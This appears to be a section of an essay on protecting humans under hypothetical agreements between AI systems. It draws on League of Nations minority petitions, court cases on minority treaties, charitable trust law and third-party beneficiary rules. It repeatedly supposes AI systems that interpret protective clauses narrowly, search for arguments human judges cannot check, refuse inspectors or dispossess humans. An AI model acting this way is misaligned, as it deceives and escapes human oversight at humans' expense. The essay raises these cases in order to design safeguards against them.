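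In April 1933, a department store in Gleiwitz, in German Upper Silesia, dismissed a Jewish manager named Franz Bernheim because of the new anti-Jewish legislation. Bernheim petitioned the League of Nations about his dismissal. He also quoted the provisions for removing "non-Aryan" public employees, lawyers, notaries, doctors and teachers, so his petition challenged the legislation on behalf of every Jew in the region.

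The League accepted the petition. Bernheim received compensation, and Germany revoked most of the racial provisions of its laws in Upper Silesia. If he had worked in Berlin, he would have had no agreement to invoke, because Germany had promised to protect minorities only in that region.

Direct access can't fully explain this success, since the League had no army and Germany could have ignored it. Bernheim's case was unusually easy to prove because the German government had published the laws he complained about. The convention also protected Germans on the Polish side of the border, which may have given Germany a reason to comply. Two AI systems would have a similar reason to take complaints seriously if each had humans on its territory whom the other cared about.

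The convention expired on 15 July 1937, and Germany then applied its racial laws in Upper Silesia too. Bernheim's petition had protected the region's Jews from those laws for about four years. If a clause protecting humans had a fixed end date and the AI system concerned was willing to wait, a human's complaint could likewise secure protection only until that date.

### Whether the procedure protected anyone

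The United Nations study credits political conditions more than the League's procedure for the minorities' mostly satisfactory treatment. Proceedings could redress wrongs, but preventing them was harder. According to the study, the Council wanted to deter serious or widespread abuse by letting governments know that someone was watching. The study does not claim that the Council tried to enforce every obligation. Some petitions failed because the matter was trivial or the facts were too hard to check, and others because members thought that insisting would do more harm than good.

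The historian Carole Fink is much more critical. In her account, governments were abusing minorities well before 1933, the minorities protested loudly, other states exploited their complaints, and the League interfered as little as possible. Critics also describe an unwritten rule that the Council would overlook a government's attempts to assimilate a minority if it thought those attempts kept the state stable, even though the treaties were supposed to protect minorities from such pressure.

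Fink's account seems closer to the truth. The committees worked in private, and according to the study itself, their position on one question is hard to determine because there are no official records. The study also relies on a book by Pablo de Azcárate, who had directed the League's Minorities Section and so had helped run the procedure he described.

The complaints of the accused governments are better evidence that petitions had some effect. These governments called the system a heavy burden and said it encouraged hostile propaganda, which suggests that they disliked public criticism. But such criticism puts pressure only on a government that cares about its reputation. An AI system might care whether other AI systems considered it reliable, because it would want to make further agreements with them. It would have less reason to care about its reputation among humans.

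### Promises to the public at large

A clause for all humans would protect far more people than any minority treaty did, much as a charity's promise is made to the public at large. If a donor gives a hospital money for medical research, the hospital has to spend it on research, but no particular patient can claim the results. The hospital might end up spending the money on lawyers if every member of the public could sue, or on something other than research if nobody could. In the United States, the state's attorney general usually enforces a charity's purposes on the public's behalf.

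A single official may be too busy to act, or may not hear of a breach. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust (property that someone must use for a charitable purpose) in California. That year, the state's supreme court ruled in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* that others with a "special interest", such as the charity's trustees, could sue too. The court still worried that the general public would bring harassing lawsuits, but trustees are few and already responsible for the charity's affairs. A later court let a donor sue UCLA, which had accepted money for a professorship in heart and chest surgery and then failed to appoint anyone qualified.

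Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested these rules on a promise with a very wide class of beneficiaries. Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit whose technology would benefit the public, and Musk gave it about $38 million. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company, and it later moved all its employees and substantially all the intellectual property it had developed by then to that company. Musk sued in August 2024. He claimed, among other things, that he had given the money on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open, and that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

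OpenAI replied that a donor has no right to enforce such a trust. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in a January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*. She relied on the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, under which the attorney general, another trustee, the donor or someone else with a special interest can sue. OpenAI also argued that Musk had cut his connection with the money by giving it through intermediaries, including funds that legally owned it and only took his advice. The judge rejected this too, partly because accepting it would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

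In third-party beneficiary terms, Musk was in the position of a promisee, because he had given the money and said he had received a promise in return. The people OpenAI's technology was supposed to benefit had no right to sue simply as members of the public. Not everyone accepts that even the donor should be able to sue. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor quoted in Fortune (2025), compared the donor to a parent who cannot choose a grown child's career. In Tewari's view, donors need a binding contract if they want to stop a nonprofit from becoming a business.

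The trial did not settle what OpenAI owed anyone. In May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors answered only questions about the time limit (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, 2026), so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. It was also unclear whether a charitable trust had ever existed. The judge had called that question "a toss-up" when she refused to halt the conversion before trial (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal in late May (Swift, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, 2026). The ruling that Musk could sue came from a single trial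 judge, so it is weak authority for other donors.

Musk lost because he sued too late, which matters for any beneficiary who depends on a promisee. He had three years to sue from the time he discovered the facts or should have discovered them. He said that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he understood the full extent only in 2023. OpenAI pointed to his own testimony that he had begun to suspect a swindle in 2017, and to the plans that Altman had sent him in 2018 and 2019. If OpenAI did break a promise to benefit the public, the public lost this chance to have a court say so because of Musk's delay. Under an AI agreement with a similar time limit, humans could lose their protection if the system that obtained the promise for them objected too late.

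The attorney general could still act for the public, and people could ask him to. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was already asking OpenAI how it planned to transfer its charitable assets. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned him to protect those assets. Five weeks later OpenAI sent him its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions". Bonta later reached an agreement with the company, and the Economic Security Project reports that a coalition then asked him to revisit it. This resembles the League's procedure, in which outsiders could write, the accused could answer and an official body decided whether to go further. But the attorney general can take a case to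 court, and a court can bind OpenAI without giving it a vote in the decision.

Bonta's office refused to support Musk's suit. California's attorney general can allow a private person, called a relator, to sue on the public's behalf. In a letter that MLex quotes, the office wrote that Musk seemed to want the charity's assets for his own use, whereas a relator normally "has no personal stake" in the outcome. The objection was reasonable, but it makes a suitable plaintiff hard to find, because ordinary people have too small a stake to sue for themselves and someone with a large stake may represent the public poorly. An AI system that sued on behalf of humans would raise the same concern if it stood to gain territory from the case.

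### What a human complaint would need

Suppose several AI systems have reserved Earth and its sunlight for humans, and one of them starts to build solar collectors in orbit. Farmers in India calculate that the collectors will dim their fields, and they write to a council the systems set up to hear complaints. If the council works like the League's, the system building the collectors will receive the letter, comment on it, join the council and vote on the outcome.

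For the letter to be more than information, the council would have to open a case whenever a complaint met fixed conditions and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. The council would need some filter, because if one person in a million complained each year, it would receive about 8,000 letters, while the League received fewer than 60 a year. But AI systems could read 8,000 letters quickly, so their number would be a poor reason not to examine them. The council could also withhold the farmers' names from the builder, which would remove the danger created by the League's ban on anonymous petitions.

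The farmers would need help establishing the facts. Bernheim could quote published laws, but humans might be unable to see what a system was doing in orbit or to understand its explanation. The council would therefore need its own inspectors and the power to make the builder disclose its plans. The farmers, or someone speaking for them, would also need to see the builder's answer and reply to it.

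Timing might matter even more. Under the League's rules, more than two months could pass before a committee saw the accused government's comments, and by then the collectors might be finished. Article 12 let a Council member raise the mere danger of a breach, which is worth copying. A human complaint should also be able to stop the work until the council decides. Some cases should open without a complaint, for example if regular messages from a human city suddenly stop, because the people affected may already be dead.

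The accused system should not have a vote. This is simple to arrange among ten systems, but if there are only two, the builder's rival would be the only council member and might rule against the builder for reasons unrelated to the farmers. Two systems would have to create, in advance, an independent judge that both trust.

The remedy is the hardest part, because humans could not enforce a decision themselves. Each system could deposit some of its resources in advance with a body it did not control, and forfeit them if it broke the promise. If the forfeited resources went to the other systems, those systems would have a reason to pursue breaches but also a reason to invent them. If the resources went to humans, the other systems would have no reason to invent breaches, but those that didn't care about humans would have little reason to pursue real ones. The systems might divide the deposit,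 giving most of it to the humans harmed by the breach and enough to whoever proved the breach to cover the cost of the case.

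## Who could interpret the agreement

Suppose Adam promised Bruno that Clara could "live in the house for life". Ten years later, Adam rents out the upper floors and moves her bed into the coal cellar. Amending the promise would require Bruno's consent, but Adam says he has amended nothing, because the cellar is part of the house. If Adam decides what the words mean, Clara can lose almost everything the promise was meant to give her without any change to its wording. If the promise calls her "our housekeeper", he could also argue that it no longer covers her, because she is 80 and no longer keeps house.

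Both kinds of dispute arose under the minority treaties, and several reached the League's court in The Hague. The court usually gave the Council an advisory opinion, which answers a legal question but does not bind the states involved. Minorities were still better off than Clara, because the state that had made the promise did not have final authority over its meaning.

### A law that never mentioned Germans

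From 1886, Prussia paid to settle German farmers in West Prussia and Posen, to strengthen the German population there against the Polish one. Some settlers received land permanently for a fixed rent, and others leased it for a number of years. After the First World War, much of this land became part of Poland, and the peace treaty gave Poland whatever the German states had owned there. A Polish law of July 1920 listed the Polish treasury in the land registers as the new owner and let it evict people who held land under a contract with the previous owner. In November 1921, a German association telegraphed the League of Nations that several thousand farming families had been told to leave by 1 December.

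The Permanent Court of International Justice's *Settlers of German Origin in the Territory Ceded by Germany to Poland* (1923) concerned settlers who had not completed the transfer of their land, or had only leased it, when the war ended. The Polish law did not mention Germans, and in a few cases it affected other Polish citizens who had bought farms from the original settlers. The Court held that this made no difference, because the treaty required "equality in fact as well as ostensible legal equality". Prussia had made these contracts to settle Germans, so the law in effect targeted Germans by targeting people who held such contracts.

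Poland replied that it was only undoing a policy of Germanisation. The Court found this understandable, but said that the minority treaty existed to prevent such measures. Poland also argued that it was using its rights under the peace treaty, and that the League could not interpret that treaty in a minority case. The Court rejected this too, because the minority treaty would lose much of its value if a state could escape it by citing another agreement. AI systems might have thousands of agreements with one another, so those agreements would need the same rule.

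No judge recorded a dissent. Poland then offered to stop the remaining evictions. The favourable interpretation came too late for settlers who had already lost their farms, but Poland offered to pay them. Under a settlement of June 1924, they were to receive at least £220 each on average.

AI systems could write a similar law without any cunning. Suppose they require every landowner on Earth to answer queries from a shared registry within a second or forfeit the land. The rule doesn't mention humans, and a few slow machines might also lose their land, but it would dispossess almost everyone the protective clause was meant to protect.

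### Schools closed to everyone

Albania's case was harder because its measure did apply to everyone. In a declaration of October 1921, Albania had promised its minorities "the same treatment and security in law and in fact" as other citizens, including "an equal right" to run schools at their own expense and in their own language. In 1933 it amended its constitution to reserve education to the state and close all private schools, including those of the Greek minority.

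Albania argued that minorities had the same right to private schools as the majority, and that the majority no longer had one, so letting the Greek schools stay open would give the minority a privilege. Greece answered that the declaration guaranteed freedom of education, and that identical rules for groups with different needs produce only apparent equality.

In the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Minority Schools in Albania* (1935), eight of the eleven judges sided with Greece. They reasoned as follows:

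1. The minority treaties had two aims: to put minorities on an equal footing with other citizens, and to let them preserve their own traditions.
2. Equality in law forbids discrimination, but equality in fact may require different treatment for people in different situations.
3. If all private schools closed, Albanian speakers would still find schools suited to them in the state system, but Greek speakers would not.
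4. Another article already guaranteed equality before the law. If Albania could abolish the "equal right" by abolishing everyone's, the promise about schools would add nothing.

The right to run schools was therefore a minimum that Albania could not take away. If the majority ever received a more extensive right, the minority would be entitled to it too.

In *Opinion individuelle*, the three dissenters, Hurst, Rostworowski and Negulesco, thought the text was clear. They reasoned that an "equal" right must be equal to somebody else's, so a right that holds whatever other people have is not equal. "In fact" meant only that officials had to respect equality in practice. The schools mattered to the minority and control of education mattered to the state, but the text gave judges no way to weigh one against the other. The dissenters accused the majority of replacing a firm rule with "an elusive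 search after a perfect equilibrium".

Both sides cited the history of the text. In May 1921 Greece had proposed a clause that entitled minorities to run their own schools and did not contain the word "equal". The majority pointed out that Albania had not contested this proposal, while the dissenters pointed out that the Council had not adopted it and had used the standard wording of the other treaties instead.

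The dissenters' reading of "equal" is the more natural one, but the majority better explained why the sentence was there. The Greek draft had left that word out. If three of the eight in the majority had read it as the dissenters did, the Greek schools would have lost their protection.

The judges' backgrounds don't explain the split neatly. Rostworowski had argued Poland's side before the Court in 1923, and Negulesco came from Romania, which was also bound by a minority treaty. But Hurst was British, and in 1922 he had served on a committee of lawyers that supported the German settlers in Poland.

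In 1923, Albania had also told the League's secretariat that it was drafting a law against private schools and that it believed the declaration allowed such a law. The Council did not respond. Albania later alleged that the head of the League's Minorities Section had shared this view at the time, but the Court saw no document confirming this. An AI system could announce a narrow reading of a protective clause years before acting on it, then treat the lack of objection as agreement.

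On Albania's reading, AI systems could ban farming everywhere and say that they had treated humans equally, since the ban would apply to AI systems too. On the majority's reading, the ban would breach a promise of equal treatment, because only humans need to eat.

### Who counts, and who decides

Poland had promised citizenship to people born in its new territory to parents who were "habitually resident there". It refused to recognise some former German citizens as Polish because their parents had lived there at the time of the birth but not on 10 January 1920, when the treaty took effect. It also argued that the League could not examine the matter, because only Polish citizens could belong to a protected minority and people whose citizenship was in dispute were at most candidates for membership.

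In *Acquisition of Polish Nationality* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice rejected both arguments because parts of the treaty protected all "inhabitants" and the League's guarantee also covered the articles on citizenship. If Poland could decide who was a citizen, and only citizens could complain, the guarantee would fail where people needed it most. One judge, Lord Finlay, agreed with the result but would have added a simpler reason, that the treaty made these people Polish citizens anyway.

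The Court held that the text referred only to the parents' home at the time of the birth. Many of the people concerned were adults with their own homes, and some of their parents might have died before 1920. Requiring a second period of residence would amount "not to interpreting the Treaty, but to reconstructing it".

Here a literal reading protected the minority. The Court said that it had to apply a clear clause as it stood, without asking whether other provisions might be better. In 1935 Hurst and colleagues repeated this principle almost word for word to support Albania's right to close the Greek schools. Reading a text literally or according to its purpose can help or harm a beneficiary, so a beneficiary can't simply hope for judges who favor one method.

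The Permanent Court of International Justice's *Rights of Minorities in Upper Silesia* (1928), a binding judgment, dealt with who decides whether a person belongs to a minority. Polish authorities had refused to admit children to German minority schools because they did not know German. Germany claimed that parents had an unrestricted right to declare that they belonged to the minority and to choose the language of their child's schooling. The convention between the two countries forbade officials to verify or dispute whether someone belonged to a minority.

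According to the United Nations study, the Court held that parents had to state truthfully which language their child spoke and could not choose the one they preferred. But officials could not check the statement, so they had to accept even a false one. The Council later had a Swiss expert test the children's German, with the consent of both governments. Poland wanted to exclude the children who failed, but the Court held in 1931 that it could not.

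This rule allowed some false claims to keep officials from rejecting true ones. The other minority treaties had no such provision, and governments elsewhere disputed people's membership based on their names or language. The League's committees seem to have accepted most claims.

### When the parties interpret their own agreement

In another 1923 case, about the frontier between Poland and Czechoslovakia, the Court called it an established principle that only those who can change or abolish a rule can interpret it with authority. By this principle, AI systems that had made an agreement could decide together what it meant. Humans would have no say, although this would be safer for them than letting each system interpret the agreement for itself, because a system that cared about humans could reject a narrow reading.

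The governments of Canada, Mexico and the United States used a power of this kind under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Only governments were parties to it, but a foreign investor could bring a claim against the host government before an arbitration tribunal. Under the agreement, the governments promised investors "fair and equitable treatment". In April 2001 a tribunal held that this promise went beyond the minimum that customary international law guarantees to foreigners, and that Canada had breached it in its treatment of Pope & Talbot, an American timber company.

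On 31 July 2001 the Free Trade Commission, made up of the three countries' trade ministers, issued a note stating that the promise did not go beyond the customary minimum. NAFTA made the Commission's interpretations binding on tribunals, so governments facing several pending investor claims were able to tell the arbitrators in those cases how to read the law.

The Pope & Talbot tribunal, which still had to set the damages, wrote in May 2002 that if it had to choose, it would call the note an amendment rather than an interpretation. It nevertheless assumed that the note was a valid interpretation, found that Canada's conduct fell below even the customary minimum, and awarded the company about $460,000. Later tribunals accepted the note. In 2003 the tribunal in ADF's claim against the United States held that it had no power to decide whether an interpretation was really an amendment. The governments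 could tie the promise to custom, but arbitrators still decided what custom required. The Mondev tribunal, which also accepted the note, held in 2002 that the customary minimum had grown since the 1920s.

The legal scholar Anthea Roberts calls investment treaties triangular, because states make them with each other but give enforceable rights to investors. In her analysis, the states keep an interest in what those rights mean. In earlier work she described how states both set the terms of a treaty as its parties and want to avoid paying when an investor sues them under it. She favours giving weight to the states' joint interpretations, but recognises that a government might use one to win a case it is about to lose.

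The NAFTA governments had some reason for restraint, because each also had companies abroad that relied on the same promise. AI systems would have a comparable reason only if they cared about humans in each other's territory. A protective clause could limit the danger by applying new interpretations only to later conduct, so that no system could use one to escape a complaint already made. It could also let an independent body decide whether an interpretation was really an amendment, a power the ADF tribunal said it lacked.

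### Resolving doubts for the weaker side

Albania had argued that judges should resolve any doubt in favour of its sovereignty. The Court had gone less far in a 1923 case about the Kiel Canal, where it accepted doubt as a reason to read limits on a state's sovereignty narrowly, but not against the plain words of a treaty. Such a rule would be bad for humans, because any clause protecting them limits what AI systems may do, and almost any clause leaves some doubt.

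American courts use the opposite rule for treaties between the United States and Native American nations. They resolve doubts in favour of the Native nation and read the words as its people would have understood them when they signed. In treaties of the 1850s, for example, nations in what is now Washington State gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish at their usual places "in common with" the settlers. The state later argued that this gave them only the same chance as anyone else to catch fish. In 1979 the US Supreme Court held that the treaties secured them a share of the catch, up to half.

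This dispute closely resembles the one about the Albanian schools. In both, the stronger side offered equal treatment under a general rule, and the judges held that the promise guaranteed something more substantial. But the American rule rests on facts that would not all be true of humans. The Native nations were parties, gave up land in return, and had an understanding of the terms that a court could try to reconstruct. Humans who took no part in an agreement among AI systems would have had no understanding of it when the systems made it.

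Another reason for the rule is that the United States wrote the treaties in English and negotiated through interpreters. This reason does apply to agreements among AI systems. If only AI systems write a clause, it seems fair to read its ambiguities against them. Contract lawyers often read an unclear term against whoever drafted it, for much the same reason. Whoever interprets the agreement would still have to be willing to apply the rule, and it helps only where there is doubt, so the systems could avoid it by stating plainly that they had promised very little.

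### How far the sample clause reaches

The meaning of the clause "Earth is reserved for its human inhabitants" is very unclear. The table compares a literal reading with one that assumes the clause is meant to let people live well on Earth and run their own affairs.

| Disputed case | Literal reading | Purposive reading |
|---|---|---|
| A system shades Earth with solar collectors | No breach, because the collectors are in space | Breach if crops or people suffer |
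| Systems fill the orbits around Earth | No breach, because orbits are not part of Earth | Breach if this cuts people off from space or lets the systems control them |
| People move to Mars | Not covered while they live there | Perhaps covered, at least by a right to return |
| People replace much of their brain with electronics | Depends on what "human" means | Covered if they still live as members of human society |
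| Systems keep everyone safe but make every decision for them | Probably no breach, because only humans live on Earth | Breach |

A literal reading mostly favours the systems, but a purposive reading protects humans only as well as the purpose it assumes, and the clause doesn't state one. A system could say that the purpose was to preserve the human species, for which a few thousand healthy people in a guarded valley would be enough, or that it was to keep people safe, and so forbid them to climb mountains, ride motorcycles or have surgery. Against such a system, humans would do better to insist on the words and argue that land "reserved for" people is land whose use they decide. The judges in the Albanian case could work out the purpose from a group of related treaties, but an interpreter of this clause would have only a single sentence, which contains almost no evidence of its purpose.

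"Inhabitants" is also ambiguous. A system might argue that it means only the people who lived on Earth when the systems made the agreement. The clause would then lapse without being amended when the last of them died, perhaps 120 years later. Poland tried something similar when it tied citizenship to where a person's parents lived on one day in 1920. The Court could reject that condition because the text clearly referred to the time of birth. The sample clause, however, mentions no time. The combined clause fixes this by adding the words "living and future".

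People much altered by technology raise the same problem as the Upper Silesian schools. If AI systems could test who was human, they could gradually tighten the test. Letting everyone declare their own status would prevent this, but an AI system could then run a billion programs that declared themselves human and claim Earth on their behalf. A Polish official had little to gain from a false declaration. A rule based on descent might work better. Anyone with a human parent would count as human for life, whatever they later did to their body or brain, and no system could examine them further. The status of scanned copies of human brains would still be in dispute, so the agreement would have to mention them.

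### Interpreters cleverer than the people they protect

Humans might not be able to follow an argument between AI systems about what a clause means. Polish and Albanian officials, by contrast, were no cleverer than the minorities they dealt with, so a Greek teacher could follow Albania's argument about equality and see what was wrong with it.

*Treaty-Following AI* addresses a related problem, how AI agents should interpret treaties between states. It proposes that states build agents that carry out instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. It names loopholes as one of the main obstacles to treaties on advanced AI, because an agent might exploit them with or without orders from its government. It considers having agents apply the Vienna Convention's general rules of interpretation, or having states write special rules into the treaty and set up their own body to settle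 disputes.

Special rules for interpreting an AI agreement would be safer for humans than those of the Vienna Convention. The Convention requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its words in context and in light of its purpose. But it also requires them to take account of later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means, so AI systems could agree among themselves on a narrow reading, much as the NAFTA governments did.

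An agent built to follow a treaty would be a safeguard, but it would follow the treaty as it understands it. A system whose goal was to fill the orbits around Earth could test millions of arguments that the treaty allows this and present the best one. Each step might look sound to a human judge, because the bias would lie in the search, which the judge would not see. A system with no stake in the result could search just as hard for arguments on the human side. It might also notice harms that people would miss, such as orbital debris that would block launches two centuries from now. But humans would then depend on that system's honesty.

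Some precautions don't require anyone to outthink the systems. The parties could attach examples to the clause before they know which of them a dispute will favour. Albania's promise of equal treatment mentioned schools "in particular", and the majority based much of its argument on those words. The parties could also borrow from the American rule and read the clause as ordinary people would understand it. They could ask a panel of people what "Earth" includes before any system has announced a plan or offered an argument. If most of the panel assume that it includes daylight, even a brilliant argument to the contrary would not count.

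## Who could amend or end the agreement

Ten years after signing their contract, Adam and Bruno receive a good offer for the house from a buyer who wants it empty. Adam asks Bruno to release him from the promise about Clara's room, and Bruno agrees. Neither brother has broken his word, because Bruno, the only person who received the promise, has given it up. Clara can stay only if the brothers had already lost the power to take the room back without her consent. Lawyers call the moment when parties lose this power *vesting*.

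Legal systems disagree about what would stop the brothers from withdrawing their promise to Clara. She may have written to Adam years ago to accept the room, or turned down a place in a retirement home because she counted on staying. Or the brothers may have stated in the contract that they would never withdraw the promise without asking her.

### When the parties can no longer change their minds

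In 1979 the four owners of a John Deere dealership in Walnut, Illinois, sold it for $350,000, payable in yearly instalments. One buyer, Dean Etheridge, later sold half of his stock to August Engelhaupt, who promised to take over half of Etheridge's debt and pay it into the sellers' bank account. In February 1986 Engelhaupt instead paid $83,385 to another of Etheridge's creditors, a bank that had taken over Etheridge's rights under the contract. The bank accepted this as full payment. The sellers, who were third-party beneficiaries of Engelhaupt's promise, sued him the next month.

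Under an Illinois rule from 1884, their right had vested as soon as Etheridge and Engelhaupt signed, and the lower courts awarded them $159,375 plus legal fees. The state's supreme court took the award away. Writing for the court, Bilandic (1997), in *Olson v. Etheridge*, replaced the old rule with section 311 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which most American states that had considered the matter already followed. Under section 311, the parties can change or cancel the promise unless their contract makes it irrevocable. They lose this power once the beneficiary, without knowing of the change,

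1. materially changes position in justified reliance on the promise;
2. sues on it; or
3. assents to it at the request of one of the parties.

The sellers had to go back to the trial court and show that they had done one of these things in time.

Bilandic reasoned that people should be free to change their contracts as long as this does not harm an outsider who gave nothing for the benefit. The sellers replied that the old rule was clear and easy to apply, but he thought justice mattered more. The result was less harsh on the sellers than it looks because they could still claim the whole debt from Etheridge, whereas humans who lost a protective clause in an agreement among AI systems would have nobody else to turn to.

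Under the first *Restatement*, published in 1932, a creditor's right vested once the creditor relied on the contract or sued, but the right of someone who was to receive a gift vested at once. Chest of Books' *Sec 396 Rescission Or Release Sole Beneficiary*, a reprint from an old treatise on contracts, gives the reasoning. Because a gift is purely a benefit, the law can presume that the recipient accepts it until they refuse. The second *Restatement* dropped the special rule for gifts after much criticism. AI systems would owe humans no debt, so a clause protecting humans would be a gift. Humans would therefore have been safest under the first *Restatement*'s rule, which most American courts no longer use.

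Section 2 of the UK Parliament's 1999 Act protects beneficiaries who have told the promisor that they assent, whether or not anyone asked them. They can assent by words or conduct, but a letter counts only once the promisor receives it. The section also protects beneficiaries who have relied on the promise, if the promisor knows of that reliance or should have foreseen it. The parties can replace these conditions with others, or reserve the power to change the promise without asking the beneficiary.

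Under article 37 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to a treaty may not revoke an outside state's right if it is established that they meant the right to be irrevocable without that state's consent. Otherwise they may revoke it, even if the outside state has relied on it for decades. Outside states have more protection against changes to duties they have accepted, because the parties normally need their consent to make those changes. By analogy, AI systems could not add to a duty that humans had accepted, such as staying on Earth, without humans' consent, but they could cancel humans' right to Earth unless the systems had meant that right to be irrevocable.

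| Rule | What makes the right permanent | Main gap for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois until 1997 | The signing of the contract | None, if a court enforces the rule |
| Section 311 | Reliance, a lawsuit, or assent that a party requested | The systems might never ask |
| UK Act, section 2 | Assent that reaches the promisor, or reliance the promisor knew of or should have foreseen | The systems can reserve the power to change the clause |
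| Vienna Convention, article 37 | The parties' intention | Humans can do nothing to supply it, and the rule covers only states |

### Whether humans could meet the conditions

Assent looks easy, since humans could send every system a message accepting the clause on the day they heard of it. Under the UK rule, that would be enough for the people who sent the message. Section 311 also requires a request for assent, but the promisee can make it. A system that cares about humans could therefore ask them to accept the promise immediately, which would protect them if the system later changed its mind.

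The beneficiaries would be about eight billion people, along with everyone born later. A child born next year has accepted nothing, and section 2 does not settle whether one beneficiary's acceptance protects the others. If acceptance protects only the person who gives it, the systems could wait until everyone who accepted had died and then amend or end the agreement. They could prevent this by agreeing at the start that any one human's acceptance protects all the beneficiaries.

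Reliance would be hard for most people to prove. Clara changed her position when she turned down the retirement home, but most people would stay on Earth whatever the AI systems had promised, because they have nowhere else to go. A system could therefore argue that they had given up nothing in reliance on the clause. Some people could answer that they had acted on it. A farmer who plants olive trees that will bear fruit for a century relies on the sunlight, and a city that stops stockpiling food relies on its safety. But people must know about a promise before they can accept or rely on it. In *AI 2027*, the public saw only a sham treaty, and the real bargain between the systems was secret.

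If permanence depends on the AI systems' intention, they can make the clause permanent with one sentence, and humans do not have to do anything. Because only the systems' intention counts, humans also have no way to secure the clause if the systems leave that sentence out. A system with no interest in humans would probably ask instead for a sentence reserving the power to cancel, because the other side gives up nothing on the day of signing by agreeing to it.

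Even after a beneficiary's right has vested, a court can dispense with their consent under the UK Act if it cannot find them or if they are mentally incapable of giving consent. The second exception is meant for people with severe dementia, for example, and the court can order compensation for them. An AI system might argue that no human can understand a proposal to rearrange the orbits of ten thousand satellites, and that all humans are therefore mentally incapable of consenting to it. An agreement that copied this exception should define incapacity by human standards.

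The parties might also get around the rule by making the original promise flexible. According to the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 Explanatory Notes*, section 2 covers changes to the contract itself. If a construction contract already lets one side alter the details of the work, that side can do so without anyone's consent, because the contract stays the same. Similarly, if a clause reserved for humans "the zone that the systems shall mark on the map each year", the systems could shrink the zone to a single valley without amending the agreement.

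### A majority without the minorities

States normally need the consent of every party to amend a treaty. Article 12 of the *Treaty between the Principal Allied and Associated Powers and Poland* set an easier procedure for changing the promises to the minorities. Any change required the assent of a majority of the League's Council. The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan agreed in advance not to withhold their own assent from any change that such a majority had properly approved.

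A simple majority of the Council could approve a reduction in Poland's duties. If France alone wanted to keep the Polish promise about schools, it could lose the vote and would then have to agree to the change. The minorities had no vote and no right to a hearing on a proposed change. Passing a resolution against Poland under the complaints procedure was harder, because it required a unanimous vote that included Poland's.

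There was a case for the majority rule. Conditions in Eastern Europe were unsettled in 1919, and a single stubborn power could otherwise have kept an unworkable provision in force indefinitely. Winning a majority of the Council was also harder than making a private deal between Poland and one friendly government. But the rule protected minorities only as long as most Council members thought the promises worth keeping. An agreement among AI systems with the same rule would depend on the indifferent systems, since they would probably hold most of the votes.

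### How Poland stopped cooperating

Poland did not use this procedure. On 13 September 1934 its foreign minister, Józef Beck, told the League's Assembly that Poland would stop cooperating with international bodies in supervising its treatment of minorities until a general and uniform system of protection applied to all states. Poland had already submitted a draft resolution on such a system to the Assembly's political committee. The announcement caused a sensation, and most delegates thought at first that Poland was denouncing the treaty, that is, declaring its promises at an end.

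The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, answered the next morning, according to *League Sensation*, a newspaper report from the time in Papers Past. He pointed out that Poland had signed the treaty and later accepted the League's procedure for supervising it, so both were binding, and that no state could release itself from its obligations on its own. Beck had tied Poland's obligations to the question of whether every state should protect its minorities. Simon said that question was open to debate, but Poland's existing promises did not depend on the outcome.

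France and Italy supported him. Their representatives accepted that states could revise the treaties, provided they did so lawfully and kept their existing promises until new ones replaced them. Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia, the three states of the Little Entente, had minority treaties of their own and might have welcomed a way out, but their council passed a resolution supporting the existing arrangements. Beck said the same day that the debate had changed nothing.

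Simon had the better legal argument. If a promisor could suspend a promise whenever it found the terms unequal, almost any promise would be worthless, because terms are rarely equal. Beck's complaint about inequality was still reasonable, as even critical British newspapers admitted. The *Daily Telegraph* doubted that a worldwide convention would help, because states would either fail to agree on one or fail to keep it.

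Polish spokesmen then explained that Beck had denounced only the procedure and that the treaties remained in force. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, he would keep attending the Council but would give it no information about minorities in Poland. He would also vote against any resolution contrary to his proposal, and his vote would be enough to defeat it.

Poland was still bound by its promise, but a Ukrainian village whose school had closed could no longer expect a committee to get an answer from the government. A Council member could still legally take Poland to the Permanent Court, but Germany, the only government that had ever done so, had announced in October 1933 that it was leaving the League.

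A promisor may refuse to cooperate with the procedure rather than denounce the promise, because denunciation is public and gives the other parties a clear reason to respond. A system that stopped admitting inspectors to its part of the solar system could say that it still honoured the protective clause. The other systems would then have to decide whether a missing report justified a confrontation. The agreement could settle this in advance by treating a refusal to cooperate as a breach, with the same penalty as harm to humans. Otherwise a system that expected to lose a case would always do better to refuse.

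### What ended the promises

After the Second World War, the UN's Economic and Social Council asked whether the minority treaties and declarations were still in force. The Secretariat's reply, *Study of the Legal Validity* (April 1950), began from the principle that an obligation continues until something ends it, and that nobody may simply presume that it has ended.

On this basis, none of three events had ended the older promises: the war, the League's dissolution or the adoption of the UN Charter. The war had only suspended the treaties between enemies. The League's dissolution removed the guarantee, but most international promises are valid without a guarantor. The Charter's human rights provisions covered equal treatment but not the special rights to schools and languages, so they did not replace the older promises.

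The five declarations to the League's Council differed because the states had made their promises to the League itself. When the League ceased to exist, there was no longer a promisee, and in the Secretariat's view the obligations were suspended until the UN decided to take the League's place, which it never did. Greek speakers in Albania therefore lost the protection of Albania's promise, even though both the Greek minority and the Albanian state still existed.

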